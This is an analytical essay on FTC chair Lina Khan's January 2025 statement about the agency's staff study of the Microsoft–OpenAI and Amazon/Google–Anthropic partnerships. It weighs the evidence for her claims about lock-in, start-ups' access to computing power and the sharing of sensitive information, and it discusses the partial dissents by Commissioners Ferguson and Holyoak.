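# Lina Khan's January 2025 Statement on the FTC's Study of AI Partnerships

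## What the FTC studied and what Khan said

Lina Khan made her two-sentence statement on AI partnerships on 17 January 2025, when she was chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law. That day the agency's staff published a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), on three deals: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic develop the AI models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Khan said such deals can tie AI developers to their investors, keep start-ups from getting what they need and reveal sensitive information.

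On 9 January, the Biden administration had seven working days left and Khan still hoped to bring a few more cases, according to Fortune's *FTC's Khan urges agency to 'stay aggressive' after she goes* (2025). The report came out on the last of those days, so other people would decide what the FTC did with it.

### The 6(b) study

The staff report came from a 6(b) study, named for the section of the FTC Act that lets the Commission order a company to file special reports or written answers to specific questions about its business, its management and its relations with other companies. The order is compulsory and doesn't require a law enforcement purpose. Section 6(f) allows the Commission to publish parts of what it learns when that serves the public interest, as long as it protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

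The FTC has long had this power, and Khan had used its results before. In 2021 the FTC published a study, begun under her predecessor Joe Simons, of 616 acquisitions that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made without going through the US system for notifying mergers in advance. Khan complained then that loopholes were "enabling deals to fly under the radar". The AI partnerships raised a related worry. A cloud provider that invests billions in an AI developer, supplies its computing and gets rights to its technology may gain much of what it would gain by buying the company. FTC staff suggested that such partnerships might be a new strategy for large technology firms.

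By late 2023 the press had reported that the three cloud providers were investing billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some of the money would come back to them as payment for cloud services. The contracts were private. In January 2024 the Commission voted 3–0 (two of its five seats were empty) to send orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It chose these partnerships because they were the largest of their kind, according to public reporting. The companies had 45 days to respond.

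The companies had to provide their agreements and the strategic reasons behind them. They also had to describe how much influence each partner had over the other in practice, including over product launches, pricing, hiring, board seats and the subjects of regular meetings. Each company had to hand over its own analyses of how the deal would affect competition, along with senior managers' documents on exclusivity, privileged access and its willingness to supply other firms. It also had to provide anything it had given to other governments. The British competition authority had already invited comments on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, and the European Commission was looking at the same deal. The British authority later opened and closed inquiries into both Anthropic partnerships.

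### Three deals and the industry around them

The AI industry relies on specialised chips to carry out the many parallel calculations needed to train and run models. Cloud providers put these chips into data centres, with the power, cooling and networking they require, and rent out access. AI developers use that computing power and very large amounts of data to make models, which run applications such as chatbots, office software and voice assistants. A chip shortage therefore limits how much computing power cloud providers can rent out, and so limits who can build a competitive model and which models application makers can choose from.

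Microsoft, Amazon and Google each design AI chips, run a cloud, train their own models and sell applications, so an AI developer that rents computing from one of them is buying from a competitor. The developer also has to buy a lot of computing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. FTC staff found it notable that the investor in these partnerships also supplies the computing, which is what the AI developer needs most.

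Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the oldest and largest. It began with a $1 billion investment in 2019, as O'Brien reported in *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership* (2024). Microsoft supplied the computing power to train OpenAI's models and in return got exclusive rights to much of what OpenAI built. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. FTC staff put the publicly reported investment at $13.75 billion.

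Amazon's investment in Anthropic is $8 billion, half of it announced in November 2024. Google's is $2.55 billion, made up of $550 million and a later promise of up to $2 billion. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Each partnership also included a spending commitment, in which the AI developer promised to buy a set amount of cloud services from its investor. According to press reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and OpenAI committed to spend "billions".

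These sums total about $24.3 billion, but that figure is rough. Staff took the sums from press reports and company announcements rather than from the documents the FTC had compelled, and the sums include both money paid and money promised. For most of the OpenAI figure, staff cited a Microsoft quarterly filing that refers to "total funding commitments of $13 billion". Some of Microsoft's investment was not cash. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, said in late 2023 that it came partly "in the form of compute".

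### What the staff report leaves out

The companies supplied information up to September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. Amazon's second $4 billion investment came between those dates, so staff had only public information about it.

Staff aggregated, anonymised or blacked out whatever would have exposed trade secrets or confidential business information. Many of their findings therefore refer to "at least one" cloud provider or partnership without naming it, and readers often cannot tell which of the three deals an internal document is about. Staff also warned against assuming that terms found in these deals apply to every relationship between a cloud provider and an AI developer.

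The report does not find that anyone broke the law. Its cover carries a disclaimer that it "does not reflect any assessment" of whether anyone engaged in illegal conduct, and that its views belong to its authors, not necessarily to the Commission or any commissioner. Staff wrote that it was "not a formal legal or economic analysis". They did not define a market in the antitrust sense, which is normally where a competition case starts, and they had heard from only the five companies inside the deals. They wrote that judging the effect on competition would also require facts from other participants in the market.

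The report is good evidence of what the partners agreed to and what they wrote about it internally, but much weaker evidence of how the deals affected anyone else. Staff discussed effects on competition in a separate chapter, "areas to watch", mostly as things that could or might happen.

The Commission voted 5–0 on 17 January to let staff issue the report, but not all five commissioners fully endorsed it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, and Holyoak, in a separate statement, dissented in part.

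### Khan's two sentences

Khan's statement appeared in the FTC's press release announcing the report. She began with a general warning that, because companies are deploying generative AI so quickly, "enforcers and policymakers must stay vigilant" against "business strategies that undermine open markets, opportunity, and innovation". In her second sentence, which contains three separate claims, she said the report "sheds light on how partnerships by big tech firms can" do harm.

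Khan said the partnerships can "create lock-in". Lock-in is when contract terms or switching costs keep a customer with its supplier even when another would serve it better. Switching costs are the money, time and engineering work needed to move to another cloud provider or kind of chip. Khan did not say who gets locked in, but she probably meant OpenAI and Anthropic, since the FTC's summary of the report in the same release refers to higher switching costs "for the AI developer partners".

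She also said that the deals can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", a harm to firms outside the partnership. The summary gives computing resources and engineering talent as examples of inputs. Economists would call this input foreclosure, in which a supplier denies rivals something they need, or makes it more expensive, to favour its own business or its partner's. Khan's wording is stronger than the summary's statement that the partnerships "may impact access to certain inputs", which leaves open the possibility that some firms would benefit.

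Khan's remaining claim is that partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". According to the summary, the cloud provider learns technical and business details that other companies may not have. Since the cloud provider also builds models, it may be learning these details from a competitor.

Khan described what partnerships of this kind can do. She did not say that any of the three had done it, and she did not name a company or allege a violation of law.

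### Was there a longer statement?

FTC commissioners often explain a vote in a separate signed document, as Ferguson and Holyoak did here. The FTC said in its press release that Khan "will be issuing a statement" too, but none has turned up. The FTC's list of technology-related statements has Ferguson's and Holyoak's on this study, and one by Khan on children's online privacy, but none by her on the AI partnerships. Nor was there one among the January 2025 entries in the FTC's general list as of June 2025, although that list had several of her statements on other matters, including ExxonMobil and the companies that manage prescription-drug benefits. The FTC's page for commissioners also has statements from her last weeks on mergers, predatory pricing and surveillance pricing.

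Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. The FTC (2025) posted the press release at 11:53 on 17 January and last changed it at 16:22 that afternoon, so nobody added a link on a later day. On 8 January, in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan Fireside Chat at the Brookings Institution*, Khan (2025) listed "investments and partnerships in AI" among the subjects of the FTC's market studies. A footnote in the published text of that speech cites the 17 January press release rather than any statement by Khan, so someone must have completed the text after the report came out.

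Either Khan never issued the document or the FTC never posted it. Her words on record are in the press release and include no supporting argument, so readers have to look to her earlier remarks for her reasoning.

### Where the argument came from

Khan had made the broader case in an essay for the *New York Times* in May 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) summed up her worry as the risk that AI would overwhelmingly benefit a handful of powerful actors. In a passage that FTC staff quoted in the conclusion of their report, Khan wrote that a few businesses control the "raw materials" that start-ups and others need to develop AI, namely cloud services, computing power and "vast stores of data". They could use that control to "exclude or discriminate against downstream rivals" and so entrench themselves further. "Downstream" means closer to the final customer. For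 example, a company that owns data centres and also sells a chatbot could deny a rival chatbot the computing power it needs.

The essay was about incumbents in general, and its argument does not depend on partnerships. An integrated cloud provider would have a reason to withhold computing from rivals even if it had never invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. An investment might add a second reason, since the provider then gains when its partner does well. The short list of inputs in the 2025 press release also omitted data, which had been prominent in 2023, and added engineering talent.

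Khan discussed the partnerships on 25 January 2024, the day the FTC announced the study, at the agency's online Tech Summit, which was organised around the layers of the industry, from chips and cloud to consumer applications. She said the FTC was examining whether ties between AI developers and large companies let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access", O'Brien reported. In an extract from the speech in Jotup's *A few key principles*, Khan said she wanted to look for bottlenecks at every layer, because "firms that capture control over key inputs or distribution channels" can exploit those bottlenecks to squeeze customers and keep their monopolies. She also asked whether a handful of firms would end up "locking us into a future of their choosing", according to MediaPost's *FTC Probing Big Tech/AI Partnerships*.

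Khan used some form of the word "lock" in all three years, but not always in the same sense. In the 2023 essay she feared that AI would lock in the market dominance of large incumbents, and in another passage, reprinted in IAPP's *Khan*, she warned of "monopolistic control that locks out higher quality products". In the 2024 speech, the concern was that the public might be locked into a future. In January 2025, lock-in most plausibly meant something narrower and more technical, an AI developer's difficulty in leaving its cloud provider. Evidence of that difficulty would not by itself show that AI was locking in the dominance of large incumbents, because Anthropic could find it expensive to leave Amazon even if cloud providers still competed hard for everyone else.

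Her position on the partnerships had also hardened over the year. In the January 2024 press release announcing the orders, she said the study would "shed light on whether" investments by dominant companies risked "distorting innovation and undermining fair competition". In her January 2025 statement, she said the report shed light on "how" partnerships "can" cause harm.

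## Khan's three claims and the evidence for them

The contracts and internal documents that FTC staff obtained support some of Khan's three claims better than others. Cloud providers clearly received sensitive information from their AI partners. The AI developers also had several contractual and technical reasons to stay with their providers, though it is hard to tell how difficult switching would have been. The claim about start-ups has the least support, because staff found a severe shortage of computing power but little evidence connecting it to the partnerships.

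### Computing power for start-ups

The worry about start-ups is input foreclosure, in which a cloud provider could withhold computing power from its partner's rivals and then profit as their customers moved to the partner. US antitrust agencies' standard test for this in mergers is in *Guideline 5* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued together in 2023. The agencies look at whether a company is able to limit its rivals' access, whether it has an incentive to, and how that would affect competition. The partnerships were investments rather than outright mergers, but staff wrote that a full analysis would draw on the same guidelines.

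The ability to shut out rivals depends on how badly they need the input and whether they can get it elsewhere. The need is well documented. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that "we are constrained on AI capacity", and Amazon said that October that nearly everyone had less capacity than demand, mainly because of a shortage of chips. FTC staff cited press reports that AI developers waited months for servers, and that one said it was impossible to get any without an existing contract or payment in advance. There is much less evidence on alternatives, because staff did not collect information from smaller cloud providers that might have had chips to rent.

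The incentive comes from the provider's stake in its partner. All three deals gave the cloud provider equity or a claim on profits, and press reports described revenue sharing in each. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion, so Microsoft had a great deal to gain from OpenAI's success.

A hypothetical example shows how the incentive depends on the provider's share of its partner's profit. Suppose a provider makes $10 million a year from renting chips to a start-up, and turning the start-up away would bring the partner an extra $30 million in profit. A provider entitled to 20% of that profit would gain $6 million and lose $10 million, so it would do better to keep the customer. With a 40% share, it would gain $12 million by refusing, more than the $10 million it would lose. In a chip shortage, the provider would lose almost nothing by refusing, because another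 customer would take the same chips. But the shortage also offers an innocent explanation for why a start-up went without chips, since the provider could not have served everyone, regardless of its stake in the partner.

Two internal documents come close to supporting Khan's claim. In one, a cloud provider complained that "a few large customers who are getting steep discounts" were using a disproportionate share of scarce graphics chips, and that this was "driving hoarding behavior". The provider described its customers' hoarding as a problem, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deprive its partner's rivals of chips. Still, a start-up that can't get chips is harmed whatever the provider intended. It is unclear from the published text whether the provider's own AI partner was one of the large customers.

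In the other document, from 2023, a provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups". These companies needed short bursts of computing power to train or adjust their models but could not sign long contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to spend billions, so a provider with too few chips would serve customers like them first. That would leave startups short of computing power even if nobody set out to harm them. Staff did not know whether the provider had since become more or less able to serve startups.

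The shortage also began before at least one of the partnerships. Staff dated the months-long waits to late 2023, but the article they cited came out in April 2023, more than five months before Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic. Amazon's deal therefore cannot have caused those waits, though Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was almost four years old by then.

It is also unclear whether the partnerships reduced the computing power left for everyone else or added to the total. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and in 2020 ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. Other developers lost access to that computing power if Microsoft would have built the machine anyway, but they lost little if Microsoft built it only because OpenAI was a customer. One provider reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell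 whatever it had built for the partner or use it internally. Staff doubted that this would be simple in Microsoft's case, because other developers might struggle to adapt their models to a machine designed for OpenAI's.

Staff also said that if exclusive contracts keep rival cloud providers from winning the biggest AI customers, those rivals may not grow enough to offer start-ups an alternative. This is plausible, but staff gave no figures for how much business the rivals had lost.

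To show harm to competition, one would need to know how each provider divided its chips between its partner and everyone else, whether prices or waiting times for the partner's rivals rose after the investment, and whether those rivals became weaker competitors as a result. The agencies give great weight to internal documents in which a company recognises that it can limit rivals' access and would gain by doing so. The published text contains no such document, but under the Department of Justice guideline, the absence of one is much less informative than its presence would be.

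### Engineers and data

FTC staff also thought the partnerships might affect access to engineers. At least one partnership provided for employee exchanges, in which employees could spend most of their time on the partner's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Another wrote that only a few groups in the world understood a particular method of training language models, so access to the right people was clearly valuable. But an exchange between partners such as Amazon and Anthropic does not take an engineer away from a start-up.

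Three deals outside the partnerships moved AI experts from start-ups to large technology companies. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each reportedly hired a start-up's AI experts and licensed its technology for a fee, without buying the company. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI in March. Adept's chief executive went to run one of Amazon's AI units in June. In August Google brought back Noam Shazeer from Character.AI, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and made him one of three leaders of work on Gemini, its main AI model. The venture capital firm Accel described such deals as "Big Tech consolidating AI talent".

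These deals are evidence of how much large companies would pay for experienced people, and three start-ups lost their leaders as a result. But they are poor evidence for a claim about partnerships, because Microsoft could have hired Suleyman without owning any part of OpenAI. FTC staff left open whether the partnerships would concentrate talent in a few firms. They did not publish a count of the engineers who moved or anything on whether start-ups then found it harder to hire.

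The staff report discusses training data mainly as something that partners share, and its "areas to watch" chapter does not describe it as an input at risk. At least one AI developer sought training data from its cloud provider's own products, and one provider wanted direct access to its partner's data. The cloud providers hold a lot of text that outsiders cannot collect from the web, such as private messages and form entries. A partner with access to this text might gain an advantage that no start-up could match. Staff did not develop that argument, and a post on the FTC's technology blog, published with the report, listed the effect of data advantages on other AI developers as a question for future work.

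### What ties a developer to its cloud provider

OpenAI had the most restrictive contract, an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft that dated from 2019 and that the companies reaffirmed in 2023. If Microsoft ran short of chips, OpenAI could not simply rent more from Amazon. Anthropic was less restricted, since it had partnerships with both Amazon and Google, and Amazon was its "primary" cloud provider rather than its exclusive one. A developer that already uses two clouds can probably move work between them more easily than one that has to set up on a new cloud, so Khan's word "lock-in" fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

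At least one contract also contained a parity clause, which required the AI developer to treat its partner's cloud as well as its own sales channel. AI developers sell access to their models both directly, through an interface that other companies' software can call, and through cloud providers' platforms. Under this clause, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or offer substantially better models to customers who bought directly. One provider listed equal features, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople as terms it had sought.

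A parity clause makes it harder for a developer to build a business that does not depend on its cloud provider, because the developer cannot use its newest model to draw customers away from the provider's platform. The clause does not stop the developer from renting computing power elsewhere, so it isn't strictly a switching cost. Customers of the provider's platform benefit because they get new models without delay.

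Chips can tie a developer to one cloud provider, because software written for one kind of chip must be partly rewritten to run on another. CUDA, Nvidia's widely used software platform, works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's. Other companies can buy Nvidia's chips, but Amazon and Google offer their own only through their clouds. A developer that has built its systems around Amazon's Trainium chips therefore has to switch chips if it leaves Amazon's cloud. Anthropic said in November 2024 that it would use Amazon's chips to train and run future models, which could make leaving Amazon more expensive over time. Cloud providers may also charge customers for moving data out, though FTC staff did not estimate what this would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

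The only example of how long a move takes is OpenAI's. In July 2019, Microsoft announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff concluded from a single change to OpenAI's public code, labeled "move to azure", that the move was still under way 17 months later, in December 2020.

That evidence is weak. The change was to the code for GPT-2, a 2019 language model that anyone could download. Two months later, a separate tool for using GPT-2 began downloading the model from Azure instead of Google's cloud, according to a release note on SourceForge (2021). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI had only moved some public download files, which a company might do long after moving its more important systems. Even if the whole migration did take 17 months, staff had no figure for what it cost or how much it slowed OpenAI's work.

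Even a contract that ties a developer closely to one cloud provider may not harm competition, because customers often accept long contracts in return for a lower price. FTC staff were concerned that AI developers might have too few investors and cloud providers to choose from to bargain well. They said it was unclear whether the developers could have got capital and computing power without accepting the other terms. Answering that would require evidence about the offers OpenAI and Anthropic turned down, and about whether other cloud providers lost enough business to become weaker competitors.

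### Amazon's first $4 billion

Staff used the term "circular spending" for investment money that returns to the investor as payment for cloud services. Amazon's first deal with Anthropic is a simple example. Amazon invested $4 billion, and Anthropic reportedly agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, an average of $0.8 billion a year. If both companies kept their promises, Amazon would get back in sales as much as it had invested and would still own its shares. The companies have since agreed to much larger sums, including, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, over $100 billion of cloud spending in ten years.

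Amazon still had to supply the computing power, so the shares were not free. Suppose supplying $4 billion of services costs Amazon $2.5 billion in chips, buildings and electricity. Amazon pays out $4 billion and receives $4 billion back, so the shares cost it $2.5 billion. But if Amazon could have sold the same capacity to other customers for $4 billion, it has given up those sales, and the shares effectively cost it the full $4 billion. This may be closer to the truth during a chip shortage.

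The arrangement shows that the investment and the cloud contract are linked. One cloud provider had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the two, yet one provider listed the cloud commitment first among the strategic reasons for its partnership. Staff thought circular spending might also help providers limit their potential losses.

Anthropic's commitment to Amazon is much weaker evidence of lock-in. If a single model cost $5 billion to train, the low end of Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026, the annual commitment would cover only 16% of the training cost. A company that expects to spend far more than it has committed can meet the commitment and still spend most of its money elsewhere. How much the commitment restricted Anthropic would depend on the yearly schedule and the penalty for falling short, and the published text includes neither.

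The money was also not always literally circular. Google had promised Anthropic at most $2.55 billion, while Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, so some of that money would have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

### What the cloud providers learned

A supplier that can see its rival's plans may copy them or act first, which gives the rival less reason to try anything new. The rival may also avoid that supplier and accept worse terms from another. Under the Department of Justice guideline, a merger can weaken competition in either way.

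There is direct evidence that cloud providers received business information from their partners. At least one provider had access to its partner's customer counts and looked at weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information, which one company described as "very sensitive". Any large investor would expect to see accounts, and a provider entitled to a share of revenue needs to know what the revenue is. But these investors, unusually, also sell competing products. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

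Technical information could matter more. At least one cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which it thought could speed up its work. One provider described partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another wrote that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining such models sooner than if it waited for its own to mature. A company in the study also raised the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

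These documents show that providers wanted to learn from companies they competed with, and that at least one had a specific plan for doing so. They do not show that a provider produced a copy or used anything the contract didn't allow. OpenAI had agreed to give Microsoft broad rights. Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Staff reported no evidence on whether developers did less research, or held back their best ideas, because a rival could see them, which is the important question for competition.

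One provider's partnership may have reduced competition even if no secrets leaked. Its executives agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense when they had already invested in a developer. If a provider gives up its own model for that reason, customers have one fewer to choose from. Neither Khan nor FTC staff emphasized this possibility.

The "crystal ball" document is about competition between cloud providers. One provider wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which would help it design chips, networks and data centres and win against tough competition. A cloud provider without such a partner would have to guess at those needs. But better planning can also make computing better and cheaper for everyone, so the harm would depend on whether other providers fell too far behind to compete.

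Cloud providers also learn from hosting other companies' models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run platforms where customers can choose among many models, including the provider's own. At least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of outside models and made business decisions based on the comparison. A provider might see that a certain kind of model is selling well and build a similar one. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in 2024, most of them from other companies, and it did not need to invest in a company to host its models. Providers get this information from running the platform, so they would still have access to it if the partnerships ended.

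### What the developers got in return

OpenAI and Anthropic received capital and computing power on a scale that few other companies could supply. Some of their discounts were significantly larger than certain of the cloud providers' advertised discounts, which could themselves be large. Google, for example, publicly offered about 56% off some AI chip rentals to customers who committed for three years. FTC staff could not say how the partners' discounts compared with those other big customers negotiated privately.

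At least one company in the study believed that only a few developers could move beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way for them to get enough computing power. If so, fewer independent developers might have been able to compete with Google's own models without these deals. The cloud platforms also gave OpenAI and Anthropic a way to reach large business customers. Anthropic's work with Amazon on chip design may help Amazon compete with Nvidia. One provider saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

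Many of these benefits are hard to separate from the risks. A discount that helps Anthropic compete with Google also puts a start-up paying the full price at a disadvantage. Engineers who fix a developer's technical problems may learn how its systems work. Staff argued that, despite the benefits to OpenAI and Anthropic, lock-in was still a concern if the two companies felt they had to partner with a cloud provider and had few to choose from. Staff did not try to work out whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

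Khan left the partnerships' benefits out of her statement in the FTC press release. One example would be enough to justify her claim that the partnerships "can" cause harm, but a reader may easily take it to mean that the harm was already happening. Staff wrote only that a cloud provider "might consider limiting" other developers' access to computing power, and that partnerships "could" increase switching costs. Ferguson pointed to this hedging when he called the chapter speculation. Staff were as direct as Khan about access to sensitive information. They wrote that the partnerships "provide" it, and used "could" only for what the cloud providers might do with the information.

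## Why Ferguson and Holyoak rejected part of the report

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, voted to publish the staff report and objected only to its "areas to watch" chapter. They thought the FTC had learned useful things about how the partnerships worked, but not enough to publish guesses about how the partnerships might affect competition. Each joined the other's statement.

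Ferguson wrote that Congress, state officials and the public "deserve to understand how these partnerships work". He said that some of the material was already public but that the companies' internal documents added to it. He also thought the description of the industry's layers, from chips to applications, could be a useful reference. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, valued the report for giving a "more granular understanding" of a few important deals than outsiders previously had.

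Both commissioners rejected other 6(b) publications outright. Holyoak dissented in July 2024 from a report on the companies that manage prescription-drug benefits, and she reminded readers that she had opposed "misguided 6(b) analysis" before. The FTC also lists a full dissent by Ferguson, joined by Holyoak, from staff research on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set prices.

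### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson first pointed out how little the FTC had studied. The inquiry took just under a year and covered three partnerships between five companies, while the FTC's study of 616 technology acquisitions took 19 months and its tobacco studies have gone on for decades. FTC staff said they kept their questions narrow because the partnerships were changing quickly. Ferguson accepted that this may have been the right choice, but he thought it "should foreclose the drawing of broad conclusions" about the AI industry, its future "or even about the partnerships themselves".

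Ferguson also noted that the staff had written in the disputed chapter that analyzing the partnerships' effect on competition was "beyond the scope of this report", and that they had hedged throughout. He concluded that the chapter was speculation and that the Commission should not have published it. He advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a study too small to support conclusions can still raise good questions, and "areas to watch" is a reasonable name for a list of them. Ferguson also needed to show that publishing the questions would do some harm. He did not say what harm, although his views on regulation suggest an answer.

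### A critic of Big Tech

Ferguson wrote that AI may be "the most significant challenge to Big Tech firms' dominance" since they achieved it, and he wanted the FTC to protect that challenge. He argued that the FTC should not "charge headlong to regulate AI", because regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle" or push its development into hostile countries. But he said the FTC also had to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI innovators "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats".

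These positions are consistent because, in Ferguson's view, too much regulation and too little antitrust enforcement could both keep the same companies dominant. He had argued in a September 2024 statement on social media companies, which he cited here, that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would further entrench the incumbents. Jung (2025), in slides for the think tank TechFreedom, summed up the FTC's likely direction under Ferguson as "balance" but "still anti Big-Tech".

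Khan emphasised that start-ups might not get the inputs they need, while Ferguson feared that an incumbent might restrain a company that could otherwise displace it. For example, a chatbot could draw users away from Google's search engine, but a developer that relied on Google for money and chips might be slower to try.

The part of the report that Ferguson accepted includes some evidence about this kind of control. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Two antitrust lawyers, Weber and Levesque, noted in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that at least one cloud provider had internally discussed buying its partner outright. None of this shows that a cloud provider stopped its partner from competing, but it gave Ferguson reason to keep looking into the partnerships even without the disputed chapter.

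### Holyoak's question about free speech

Holyoak wrote that the report "leaves no doubt about the significant roles" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI products and markets. This broad claim about the industry is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's view that the study was too narrow to support such claims, yet each commissioner endorsed the other's statement. They could reply that a company can play a significant role without harming competition, and that the size of these deals is enough to establish that role.

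Holyoak also suggested investigating in future work whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers include terms or design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products. A cloud provider might, for example, agree to host a chatbot only if the developer made it avoid certain political subjects, and the chatbot's users would probably never learn of the contract. Companies can also use generative AI where users don't see it, for instance to moderate posts on social media. Holyoak said that some companies offering cloud services connected to AI development had been willing to engage in "lopsided censorship", and that some cloud providers and AI developers had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would build or deploy AI.

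Holyoak's question is reasonable, since parity clauses in a cloud provider's contract can already affect which models a developer offers its own customers, and when. But she cited no term restricting speech in any of the three partnerships, so she had less evidence for her concern than staff had for most of theirs. She did present it as a topic for research, in a statement under her own name.

### Was the chapter speculation?

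Ferguson's description fits some of the chapter, especially the suggestion that a cloud provider might withhold computing power from its partner's rivals. Staff published no document in which a provider considered this, and they had not questioned outside firms or defined a market.

Other parts of the chapter rest on company documents. Those about chip hoarding and unserved start-ups are the most direct internal evidence on whether start-ups could get computing power, and a reader who took Ferguson's advice to skip the chapter would miss them. The chapter on contract terms, which he did not object to, also contains some guesses, such as that working with AI developers "could potentially allow" cloud providers to design chips more quickly. Ferguson's case would have been stronger if he had objected to particular claims rather than a whole chapter.

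The FTC can conduct a 6(b) study without a law enforcement purpose, so it did not have to prove harm before publishing the report. Ferguson didn't dispute this, so he was objecting to the FTC's judgement rather than its legal authority.

The FTC's original plans give him some support on that question. When the FTC announced the study, it said it wanted "a better internal understanding" of the partnerships "and their impact on the competitive landscape". Staff later excluded that impact from the scope of their report. They could also have given the commissioners a list of unanswered questions without publishing it.

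Staff argued that the report would help the FTC evaluate such partnerships "now, and not years after the fact". Khan had a similar reason to act early. Weber and Levesque report that at the January 2024 Tech Summit she criticised the FTC's "hands-off" approach to consolidation in the technology industry in the late 1990s. If the agency waits for complete evidence, the companies may by then have built their businesses around contracts that are hard to undo, but speaking too soon may discourage investments that would have helped a new competitor.

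The FTC could have reduced both risks by questioning some start-ups and smaller cloud providers before publishing. That would probably have taken months, and the new administration would take office in three days.

There is some evidence that people repeat official speculation inaccurately. Staff wrote that a cloud provider might consider limiting computing power for developers "other than its partner". In a blog post the same day, the FTC described this as a possible limit on both partners and non-partners. Weber and Levesque repeated the blog's broader version months later, though no new evidence supported it.

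News coverage also made some of the report sound firmer than it was. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025) reported that "the commission" said the deals "raise the risk" of cloud providers fully acquiring the AI developers. Staff, who did not speak for the Commission, had written only that the deals "leave open the possibility" of this. But the staff's sentence summarised the contract terms, so removing the "areas to watch" chapter would not have prevented the misreading.

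The FTC's blog post ended with six questions for future work, including whether cloud providers steer customers towards their own models and how they share information between their investment, cloud and AI teams. That format would have been better for the whole chapter, because readers are less likely to mistake a question for a finding. Staff could have listed the evidence they had on each question and what they still needed to answer it.

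### Khan's firmer wording

Khan's sentence in the press release covers the same subjects as the disputed chapter. Neither dissenter mentioned it, but Ferguson's objection applies more strongly to her sentence than to the chapter because her wording is firmer than the staff's. She also spoke of "partnerships by big tech firms" in general, although the staff had warned against generalising from the three partnerships they studied.

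The objection most weakens Khan's claim about start-ups, since nearly all the evidence for it comes from the disputed chapter. Her claim about lock-in has some independent support, because the chapter on contract terms describes exclusivity and spending commitments. That chapter also documents the sensitive information that cloud providers received, so Ferguson's objection there affects only Khan's further claim that the information "can undermine fair competition".

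Khan was free to give her own opinion, and her statement was not part of the staff report. But many people would have learned about the report from the press release or news stories based on it. Bloomberg quoted her sentence about the partnerships in full and did not mention either dissent.

### Reactions to the report

The other two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, voted to publish the report, but the FTC's press release lists no separate statement from either. Khan's promised statement never appeared, so none of the three Democrats seems to have published a reply to Ferguson.

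Slaughter had said at the Tech Summit a year earlier that there was no "AI exception" to antitrust law and, according to Weber and Levesque, criticised the cloud providers for structuring the partnerships to avoid notifying the government in advance. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, loans that later turn into shares, which investors do not have to report until they convert. Microsoft did not report its investment because it did not gain control of OpenAI, which was also exempt as a nonprofit. The lack of advance notice is a good reason to study the contracts, but it doesn't answer Ferguson's objection to publishing conjecture about them.

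Rima Alaily, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, defended the company's partnership with OpenAI. She told Bloomberg that it had "enabled one of the most successful AI startups in the world" and had led to thousands of new startups. She did not address whether OpenAI could easily leave Microsoft's cloud or whether other startups could get enough chips. Google, Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment.

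The harshest criticism came from the Lexington Institute, a think tank. In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, Steidler wrote that the study had "found nothing" and called the report a "nothing-burger". He compared Khan to a prosecutor whose indictment makes the front page while the later acquittal is buried. The institute also told the FTC, in *Returning The FTC’s Focus To Consumer Protection (Public Meeting Comments)*, that the agency "is not an AI regulator".

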